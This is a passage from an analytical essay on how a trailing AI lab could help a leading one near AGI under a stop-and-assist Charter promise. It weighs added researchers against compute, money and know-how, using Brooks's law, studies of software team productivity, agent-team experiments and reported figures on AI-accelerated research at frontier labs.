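If the project has only four months left, 2,000 researcher-months of work remain, and 650 of those are left when the newcomers become useful. The 700 researchers finish them in 0.93 months, which saves about two days. With the 10 per cent loss, they need 1.03 months, and the project ends a day late.

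| Work left when 200 people join a staff of 500 | Finish with no lasting loss | Finish with a lasting 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18.2 months | 19.9 months |
| 12 months | 9.6 months | 10.4 months |
| 4 months | 3.93 months | 4.03 months |

Teaching the newcomers takes 50 people's work for three months, or 150 researcher-months. Once they are up to speed, the 200 newcomers make up for this in three-quarters of a month, so the leader gains if it has more than 3.75 months of work left. With the lasting loss, the larger group does the work of only 130 extra people, which raises the threshold to about 4.2 months. If the loss exceeded 28.6 per cent, 700 people would produce less than 500 did before, and adding the newcomers would never speed up the project.

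By this reasoning, the Charter's suggested two-year trigger would bring the helper in early enough. A helper that waited until it was sure the leader would win might well arrive too late to be useful.

If ramp-up took six months instead of three, the leader with a year of work left would still finish early, after 10.7 months. If the last three of the twelve months were a training run that extra staff could not shorten, the help would save 1.5 months instead of 2.4, or one month with the lasting loss.

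A simulation of a real software project also suggests that Brooks's law depends on timing. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) modeled how hiring, teaching and progress affect one another over time. In the simulation, adding staff always made the project more expensive, which would hardly matter to a lab racing to AGI, but did not always make it later.

In a companion paper, *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid used the model and found that turnover, hiring and the time newcomers needed to settle in could increase a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 per cent. Turnover is a serious risk for a leader that takes in a rival's staff, because its own researchers spend time teaching the newcomers whether or not they stay. If all 200 newcomers in the example left after three months, the leader would have lost 150 researcher-months,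 or about nine days of its original staff's work.

### Do larger teams produce more?

The 10 per cent loss in the example is a guess. Researchers have tried to measure such losses in open-source software projects, where public records show who changed what and when. Two groups with links to ETH Zurich studied these projects and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, analysed 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They found that output grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. They offered two explanations. One contribution may prompt others, as when somebody spots a bug in new code and fixes it. Alternatively, since a few people do most of the work in open-source projects, a larger group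 may be more likely to include one of them.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer replied in 2016 with a study of 58 large projects, in which output per member fell as teams grew. According to Maillart and Sornette's answer, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), output per member was proportional to team size to the power −0.75 when Scholtes's group counted commits (saved sets of changes) and to the power −0.86 when it measured how much text the commits changed. At those rates, doubling a team raises its total output by only 10 to 19 per cent.

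Much of the disagreement comes from how each group defined a team. Sornette's group counted the people who contributed during a five-day window and compared that number with the output of the same five days. Scholtes's group counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, on the grounds that a developer who has been inactive for longer has less than a 10 per cent chance of contributing again.

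Sornette's and Scholtes's groups could both measure the same project correctly and get different results, because they count team members differently. Suppose a project has 100 people on its 295-day list. In a quiet week ten of them make 20 commits, and in a busy week twenty of them make 50. By Sornette's count, the team has doubled and its output has risen two and a half times. By Scholtes's count, the team had 100 members in both weeks. If another hundred people then each fix one small bug and never return, Scholtes's count doubles while weekly output hardly changes, so output per member roughly halves.

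Both measures are biased when applied to a lab. Sornette's team size excludes anyone who spends a week learning the code and contributes nothing, so the data omit ramp-up time. Busy periods also draw people in, so a larger team may be the result of more activity rather than its cause. Scholtes's measure includes many people who have effectively left, whereas a lab's payroll does not.

The method of analysis also affected the results. Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each group's method to the other's projects in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*. Using Sornette's method, they found that output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. Using Scholtes's method, they found that it grew more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 projects they could trace from Sornette's sample. The choice of projects, which both sides had blamed, therefore explained only a small part of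 the dispute.

Gut and Goldman then found a bias in each method. They could reproduce Sornette's results only by discarding periods in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant. This removes slopes close to zero, and restoring them lowered the average exponent by about 15 per cent. The bias in Scholtes's method comes from the start of a project, when developers often upload code they wrote before opening the project to the public, so a handful of people seem to produce an enormous amount in the first weeks. When Gut and Goldman left out the first 330 days, the number of projects in Scholtes's sample whose output grew faster than their teams rose from none to 11. Correcting both biases and using all the projects halved the gap between the two methods.

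*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev et al., 2022) gives the most useful figure for a large lab, although the research group includes Scholtes and was not neutral. The group sampled 201 projects across the full range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 members, so that GitHub's many tiny projects would not outweigh the large ones. Doubling a team was associated with 22 to 30 per cent less output per member, assuming the pattern of collaboration stayed the same, so total output was still 40 to 56 per cent higher.

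Going from 500 researchers to 700 is about half a doubling, so at these rates each person would produce 11 to 16 per cent less, and the leader in the example would finish after 10.5 to 10.9 months. At the steeper rates of decline from Scholtes's study, it would finish after about 11.5 to 11.9 months, and the newcomers would save time only if the leader had more than six to nine months of work left. Even the pessimists' figures therefore imply a gain in this example, though sometimes a very small one. The optimists don't expect much more for a group of this size, since Sornette's group found that the extra productivity was largely confined to projects with no more than 30 or 40 developers.

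Volunteers who come and go are a poor model for salaried researchers, and none of these studies followed a team that took in hundreds of experienced people at once. Company data are also inconclusive. Gut and Goldman cite an analysis of industrial projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases could not show with confidence that larger projects were more or less efficient. The measurements are also unreliable. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software projects with four different data-extraction tools. The figures often differed substantially, and in one case the overall conclusion changed with the tool.

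In most of these studies, a few people do a large share of the work. That is probably true in AI research too, so the leader might gain more from the helper's twenty strongest researchers than from the next 180, and it would have far fewer people to teach. Brooks similarly recommended a "surgical team" in which a few highly skilled developers make most of the changes and everyone else supports them.

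### What an outside researcher has to learn

An experienced researcher from another frontier lab knows the published methods, has probably trained large models, and may have worked with some of the leading lab's staff. But they don't know how that lab does things.

The rival's researchers would have to learn how the lab works, and much of that is not written down. They would need to understand the training stack, the layers of software that spread one model across many thousands of chips and restart the run when some of them fail. The chips may be unfamiliar too. Google, for example, trains its models largely on processors of its own design, which need different software from the Nvidia chips common elsewhere. The researchers would also have to learn where the training data come from, how the lab filters them, which tests it relies on, and how to book computing time. Unless they knew what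 colleagues had already tried, they would spend weeks repeating failed experiments.

Small coding studies suggest that general skill is a poor guide to how quickly people learn unfamiliar tools. In the *Echoes of AI* (2025) experiment, developers worked on a program built with tools that many of them did not know. How long they took to learn the tools varied widely, even among people who rated their Java skills the same. Gote and colleagues found that developers who mostly changed other people's code produced less, and newcomers to a lab change almost nothing but other people's code in their first few months.

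The leader may also slow the newcomers down on purpose. A careful lab would not give 200 current or recent employees of its fiercest competitor access to its strongest models on their first day. The more safety-conscious the leader is, the longer they might have to wait.

The helper's researchers would have some advantages over ordinary recruits. Someone who leaves a lab for a rival must leave its confidential information behind, but a lab that had agreed to help could let its researchers bring code, data and records of failed experiments. It could also send whole teams that already work well together and have them continue working on the same problem. For example, a team sent to build tests for dangerous capabilities might only need to learn how to run the leader's models.

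### Meta's attempt to buy a research team

Meta has come closest to testing what happens when a lab adds many of its rivals' researchers at once. In April 2025 it released the Llama 4 models, which disappointed many outside developers, and then postponed the largest one. Like Brooks with OS/360, Meta responded to a troubled project by adding people.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of the month Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge and eleven prominent recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dozens more followed over the summer. Some left almost at once, including two who returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the new organisation but spared the group of star recruits. Wang told staff that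 a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, which is Brooks's point about coordination.

The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after the lab opened. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September that Meta had since launched a family of open-source Muse models and an assistant. Tulloch, who had joined from the start-up Thinking Machines the previous autumn, had put off leaving until the launch.

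Nine months is quick for a team from different companies, and the result was good enough for Meta to build products on. But Meta has not caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Muse also replaced the Llama models, so the newcomers mostly started a new project instead of speeding up the old one. A leader close to AGI would not want to start over. Nobody knows how Meta would have done without the recruits, or how much of the improvement came from the chips it was buying at the same time.

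Some AI researchers change labs repeatedly. Ina Fried of Axios reported in August 2026 that Luke Metz had joined Meta's lab (*Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). He had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year, after a spell at Thinking Machines. After each move, the researcher has to get up to speed again, and the old lab loses some of what it spent on teaching them. Researchers who arrive because their employer has given up its own project might be more likely to leave, since they did not choose the move, but evidence on this comes mainly from company mergers.

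Meta's experience with a safety team is even closer to what the Charter's promise might involve. In late June 2026, Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests the safety of AI systems and had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It dismissed them about three months later. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026) and, according to the Korean outlet iNews24, blamed a clash of working styles (Jeon, 2026).

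Three months is the ramp-up time in the worked example, so Meta may have done most of the teaching and received little work in return. The company has not explained what clashed. Still, safety staff may be especially prone to such clashes, because their job includes telling the people who build the models to slow down. If a helper sent only safety researchers, the leader would have to want that advice.

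### Can AI shorten the ramp-up?

Brooks wrote about projects in which people trained the newcomers. Labs now have AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision and can answer many of the questions newcomers used to ask colleagues.

Newcomers appear to gain a lot from help with getting started. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring software engineers' work, reports that an AI tool cut new employees' time to their first code contribution by 65 per cent by setting up their computers, finding the documentation and guiding them through the code. It also describes an experiment in an organisation of about 4,000 developers, where managers gave some new employees a trivial first task. As expected, these employees made their first contribution 30 per cent sooner than the others, but they also made 23 per cent more contributions over the following year.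 Interviews suggested that the task helped by teaching them the tools and the team's vocabulary.

AI also seems to help people most with work they know least about. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two trials from the early years of AI coding tools. In one, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, output rose by 26 per cent on average, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In the other, experienced open-source developers who used AI on their own projects took 19 per cent longer, though they thought they had been faster. Today's agents are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to how much experts gain now. But if newcomers still benefit more than experienced developers, AI weakens the part of Brooks's argument about ramp-up.

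In the worked example, cutting the ramp-up from three months to one would let the leader finish after 8.9 months instead of 9.6. Even if only four months of work remained when the researchers joined, a one-month ramp-up would let it finish after 3.2 months, saving more than three weeks. However, researchers are still far from fully productive when they make their first code contribution, and an assistant can only pass on what somebody has written down or what it can find in the code and experiment records.

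### Brooks's law for people with agents

Agents may worsen the other half of Brooks's argument, the work of coordinating a larger team. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an "AI-era Brooks's Law", in which agents multiply each person's output by τ and each additional person adds β + γτ of coordination work. Here β is the ordinary work of coordinating with one more colleague, and γ is the work of checking each unit of that colleague's output and fitting it in with everyone else's. As agents improve, τ rises, and so does the coordination work each new person adds. The paper predicts that organisations will shrink into small, independent teams, and that five engineers with agents could match fifty without them.

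This theoretical argument assumes that people must spend their own time checking and combining the work. If agents did most of that too, both γ and the burden would fall, but at many companies agents don't do so yet. The title of a 2026 study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describes the problem. The study covers a software company with several hundred engineers that gave its staff AI coding tools without spending limits.

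If review is slowing the leader down, the helper's senior researchers could be more useful than Brooks would have expected, because few other people can judge whether an agent's idea for a training method is sound. But they would need time to learn the system a change affects before they could review that change properly.

### Brooks's law for agents

A leading lab that needs more workers could also run more AI agents instead of adding the rival's researchers. Agents don't need to be recruited and don't resign, and each new copy starts with the same skills. But in experiments, teams of agents have had many of the problems Brooks described.

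*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same amount of computation, so a team could not do better simply by using more. Relative to single agents, team performance ranged from 81 per cent better on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. These results match Brooks's distinction between work that can be divided and work that can't.

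Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already solve about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less to gain and coordination still added overhead. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked the results, and about fourfold when a central agent reviewed the work.

Programming tests gave similar results. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add different features to the same program while sending each other messages. The pairs succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Zhu calls this "the curse of coordination" in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

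Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and file exchange in 1,902 runs of programming teams with up to sixteen agents. At first the number of messages grew almost with the square of the team's size, as Brooks's formula would suggest. But much of that growth came from introductions at the start, and it levelled off in the largest teams as agents began to message everyone at once. Brooks's formula therefore overstates the coordination effort for a group that can organise itself. When agents had to share information through common files instead of messages, eight-agent teams produced about 42 per cent less text on tasks that otherwise needed many messages. The same rule added work on tasks where files already carried most of the information.

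Destefanis and Aste also deliberately overstaffed some teams, giving eight agents a task with four parts. The four agents with nothing to do sent 62 per cent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Two hundred researchers joining a lab that has prepared no work for them could easily have the same effect.

Another failure came from a convention that nobody was responsible for setting. Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, and all ten runs failed because the agents discussed but never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end. Two labs that combined their work would have thousands of such conventions between them, from how they label data to when they stop a training run, and some of the differences would be hard to notice.

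Wu and colleagues had 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Each agent processed the least text when there were about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. This doesn't show that eight is the best size, because an agent may also process less text when it has less to do. Wu and colleagues then organised the agents like Brooks's surgical team, with specialised roles and a coordinator. Quality and cost were about the same as with other arrangements, but the work took longer, which makes this a poor choice for a lab that wants to move faster.

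The agents in all these experiments were weaker than the models labs now use for their own research, and the tasks were small. Stronger models may coordinate better. They may also need less help from one another, if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues to hold. Either way, a leader with good agents would have less use for extra programmers. It would still want people who know something its own staff and agents don't, such as why a promising method failed at the other lab.

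## Would chips, money or know-how help more than people?

Besides staff, a helper could offer a leading lab compute, money or know-how, but the lab benefits only from help that supplies something it lacks. New researchers will mostly wait for compute if the lab's chips are already fully booked, and extra chips are wasted if it has no ideas worth testing. Which kind of help is worth most depends on how well researchers and compute can replace each other, and economists' estimates of that contradict one another.

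### How researchers and compute combine

AI researchers think of changes to a model and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Economists describe such a process with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The simplest version for AI research is

output = √(researchers × compute)

Output here means the pace at which the lab finds better methods. Doubling either the number of researchers or the compute multiplies output by √2, a gain of 41 per cent, and doubling both doubles it.

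In this formula a lab can always make up for missing chips with more people, though at a worsening rate. Real research may be less flexible. Economists measure the flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The square-root formula has σ = 1. If σ is higher, people and chips replace each other easily. If it is lower, whichever is scarcer holds the lab back, and at σ = 0 the lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car. The general formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is

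output = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how many times faster research goes if a lab adds researchers and its compute stays the same.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the original pace.

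The earlier example of a leader with 500 researchers and a year of work left assumed that output rises in proportion to staff, which is true only if compute rises too. If compute is fixed and the square-root formula holds, the 200 newcomers let the leader finish after about 10.7 months, rather than the 9.6 in that example. If the helper instead sends 40 per cent more compute and no people, and the chips take three months to bring into use, the leader finishes after 10.6 months. If it sends both, the leader finishes after 9.5 months. With these numbers, people and chips save about the same amount of time, and sending both saves nearly as much as the two separate savings combined.

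### Do people and chips replace each other?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a lab keeping its costs down will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The more strongly labs respond to this change in price, the more easily compute and people must replace each other, and the higher σ is. This approach gave σ = 2.58, which means people and compute replace each other easily.

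They then replaced compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They did this because a new method usually has to be tested on something close to a full-sized model, and full-sized models keep growing. Chips got cheaper over the decade, but the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so additional people would be almost useless without more experiments to run.

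Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their headcounts include sales and office staff. No lab publishes its research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

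The two estimates may describe different kinds of work. If a lab can predict how a method will behave in a large model from a test a thousandth the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use, so clever people save a great deal of compute. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Anthropic's Science of Scaling group has roughly this purpose, trying to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run. Some questions can only be answered by the large run itself, and a project close to AGI probably has more of them, so the low estimate looks like the better guide to the final year of a race.

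Other economists have not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within research as complements, so the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest, but its model leaves out shortages of experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them and lists five inputs that could run short: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI agents, compute for training, and data. A leader could be short of any of these, and the helper would have to find out which before choosing what to send.

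### How much research AI already does

Labs can now get research labour by running agents, which favours chips over people. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show that agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks its researchers delegated that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

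The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Udinmwen (2026) puts the top end at $23,000 a day in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson found that spending was still rising steeply in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Agents are much better at some jobs than others. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models on chips. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. When the company sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people, although they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

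Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that scores on an internal index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes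 other developers' models, benchmark scores may not reflect harder work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

If AI doubled the pace of the whole project, it must have multiplied the researchers' labour by much more than two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better methods and larger training runs. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Under the square-root formula, with compute for experiments held fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the increase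 needed today at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

OpenAI's survey points to a smaller effect. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7, far less than ten, though the question was hypothetical and the companies differ. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely with the models of that time.

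Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another reason to lower estimates of AI's share of that acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but Tadepalli points to the compute used for experiments, which the company had every reason to expand once AI made its researchers more productive. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company keeps its split between kinds of compute secret. It also cancelled a planned METR review of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

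The size of the effect matters less to a helper than how it changes the value of adding another researcher. Suppose agents have already multiplied the leader's research labour by ten while its compute stayed the same. The table shows how much doubling either one would then add.

| σ | Doubling labour again adds | Doubling compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 78% | 17% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 83% |

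The answer therefore depends on how Whitfill and Wu's disagreement over σ is resolved. If σ is high, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a helper should send people. If σ is low, a leader with many AI agents has labour to spare, and the helper should send chips.

Chips have two advantages over people. Agents run on chips, so a lab can turn compute into labour but cannot turn people into compute. Each added researcher also now brings a large bill for agents. Two hundred newcomers using agents like the median OpenAI researcher would consume $480,000 worth a day at list prices, although the lab that owns the agents pays less than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would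 stop the acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, the leading lab may not urgently need more chips or more people.

The people still worth sending are the few who choose which ideas to test, since that is where OpenAI's staff found agents weakest.

### Handing over compute

A frontier lab could give a competitor a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and Anthropic had significantly less. If OpenAI had given Anthropic all of its compute then, Anthropic's would have more than doubled. In practice, the helping lab would keep the chips it needed to serve its own customers and transfer only those it had used for research and training.

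The chips would stay where they are because they depend on the data centre's power supply and cooling. The leader would take over the helper's contract, or the helper would keep it and let the leader log in. Either arrangement would usually need the consent of the helper's suppliers.

The leader would also have to make its software run on the new machines. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips each have their own programming tools. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX hide some of the differences, but to get full speed a lab must rewrite the routines that do the heaviest arithmetic. It must also divide the model among the chips in a new way, because each maker connects its chips differently, and then check that the answers still match.

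That last step can go wrong without anyone noticing right away. In September 2025 Anthropic, which runs Claude on all three kinds of chip, reported that three bugs had degraded Claude's answers for weeks. One was a misconfiguration on its TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another came from a fault in the compiler that translates programs for TPUs. Agents may not save much of this work yet, given how often OpenAI's agents failed at writing inference code, which is similar work.

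How easily one lab could use another's chips therefore depends on the two labs. Anthropic could use almost any lab's chips. A leader that trains on Nvidia chips would have no trouble using those of a helper that also trains on Nvidia, but it might need months to make good use of a large stock of TPUs.

Training one model on both labs' chips is harder. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same step and exchange corrections to the model before starting the next, so a slow link between sites leaves chips idle. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way across several data centres, using its own fast network and the same type of chip throughout. Google DeepMind researchers have also developed DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and then averages its results with the others. Developers have used such methods to train much smaller models across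 continents.

The leader may not need to connect the sites. It can keep its largest training run at home and move experiments, tests and agents to the helper's chips, since that work splits into separate jobs. OpenAI's experience suggests a lab can reassign chips quickly. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips devoted to Astra-class training by trial and error fell by 59 per cent. Other models' share of that work rose enough to make up about 85 per cent of the drop. But those chips already ran OpenAI's software, so moving work to another lab's chips would take longer.

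### Rivals already sell each other compute

AI companies often sell compute to direct competitors. Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic, yet Google supplies Anthropic with chips and owns part of it. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain targets. The table lists the main compute deals between companies that both train their own models, as the companies announced them.

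| Supplier and customer | Announced | Size | When the customer can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | December 2024 | Nearly 500,000 Trainium chips at opening | October 2025 |
| Google, Anthropic | October 2025 | Up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars | During 2026 |
| Amazon, OpenAI | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | Some at once, all by the end of 2026 |
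| Microsoft, Anthropic | November 2025 | $30 billion | Not stated |
| Google and the chip designer Broadcom, Anthropic | April 2026 | Several gigawatts of TPUs | From 2027 |
| SpaceX, Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Within a month |

The SpaceX deal is the closest to what a stop-and-assist promise would need. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's xAI earlier in the year, and it let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built to train its Grok models. The chips were already running, so Anthropic expected to have them within weeks, whereas deals that depend on new construction take most of a year or longer. A helper that stops training would also have installed chips sitting idle, so its compute could reach the leader faster than its researchers could become familiar with the leader's project.

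These suppliers all still compete. Google develops Gemini, Amazon and Microsoft build their own models, and xAI had moved its training to a newer site. They sell because the chips earn money, and an investor in a rival also profits if the rival wins. The deals show that a lab can use a competitor's chips on a huge scale, but they provide little evidence about whether a lab would hand over the chips it needs for its own best model.

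Chips also give the supplier power over the customer. According to a PYMNTS analysis, *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026), the high cost of AI is driving companies to share computing and form partnerships with cloud providers, with real gains in efficiency. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk–OpenAI Fight Signals AI Antitrust Battle* (2026), the law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy asks whether leading AI firms will stay independent or come to depend on technology giants for capital and computing. A leader that relied on its helper's data centres would face the same problem. The dependence would be useful to the helper, which could switch the chips off if the leader dropped its safety commitments.

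### Does money still matter?

The leading labs are not short of investors or income. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. If investors believed a lab was within two years of AGI, it could presumably raise almost any sum.

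The leader could not spend the sum quickly. As the deals show, money committed to new data centres takes about a year to become usable chips, which is half of the Charter's suggested two-year window. A helper's cash would get the leader compute sooner only if the leader used it to outbid someone for existing chips. That is possible, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to uses other than frontier AI, but the leader could do the same with its own money.

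Money would help more if the leading lab were poorer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a lab with a budget like MiniMax's or Zhipu's pulled ahead through some breakthrough, a richer lab's money could let it attempt more, but its small budget also makes it unlikely to be ahead.

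A gift of money could better serve the promise's other purpose, which is to give the leading lab time for testing. A lab that owes interest and has signed chip contracts on the assumption of fast growth is under pressure to release its next model on time. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion suggest how strong that pressure can be. Enough cash to cover a lab's interest and chip bills for six months would not speed up its work, but it would let the lab afford to delay a release by six months for testing.

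### Know-how

A lab's most valuable secrets are in what researchers call its training recipe: which data to use and in what order, how to build the model, how fast to adjust it, and how to train it further on difficult tasks. A recipe is easy to send, but labs guard theirs closely. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The material METR could not publish included estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks, which reveal less than a recipe would.

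Those secrets belong to a leading lab, though, and a helper is by definition behind. The leader will already know much of what the helper knows, because both labs read the same papers and hire from each other. Suppose the helper's private discoveries make training 2.5 times as efficient, and the leader has already found three-quarters of them (on a logarithmic scale). The rest would multiply the leader's efficiency by 2.5^0.25, or about 1.26, which is equivalent to 26 per cent more training compute. If the leader's own methods triple in efficiency every year, that would save about two and a half months. So even a small unshared part would be worth having, provided the two labs' discoveries work together.

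Chips, money or know-how often may not help more than people. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, and that a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale may account for much of the rest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of such a change, multi-query attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to generate text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

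If the leader has more compute than the helper, a method that looks promising at the helper's scale may be less useful at the leader's, and one the helper rejected may turn out to be important. The helper's records of failed experiments would still let the leader avoid some approaches that don't work, but only if the records include the size of the model in each test.

If Epoch AI is right, data would be the most useful part of the package. It would also be the hardest to hand over. The helper could share material it made itself, such as automatically graded practice tasks, but licences for books and news archives often name the licensee, and privacy promises cover conversations with customers.

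A finished model is technically easy to transfer. A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, takes up about four terabytes at two bytes each, and a ten-gigabit connection moves that in under an hour. But the leader can't average the helper's parameters with its own, because the two models have different structures. It could run the helper's model beside its own or learn from it through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation helps a weaker lab catch up with a stronger one, so a leader would gain only in areas where the helper's model is still better, perhaps a branch of science or a programming language. The leader could get the outputs for most of these areas by buying ordinary access, if the helper lifted its ban on using outputs to train competing models.

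A lab that helps a competitor in stages would do better to share chips before training recipes, because it can take back the chips but not the recipes.

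## What happens to research teams when companies merge?

In a full merger the leader would get the helper's people, chips and know-how all at once, and nothing in the Charter rules one out. The failure rate that business writers often repeat for mergers, 70 to 90 per cent, is mostly based on what happened to the buyer's share price. That is a poor guide to how fast a research team works, so the figure gives little reason to prefer another form of help.

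### Where the failure rate comes from

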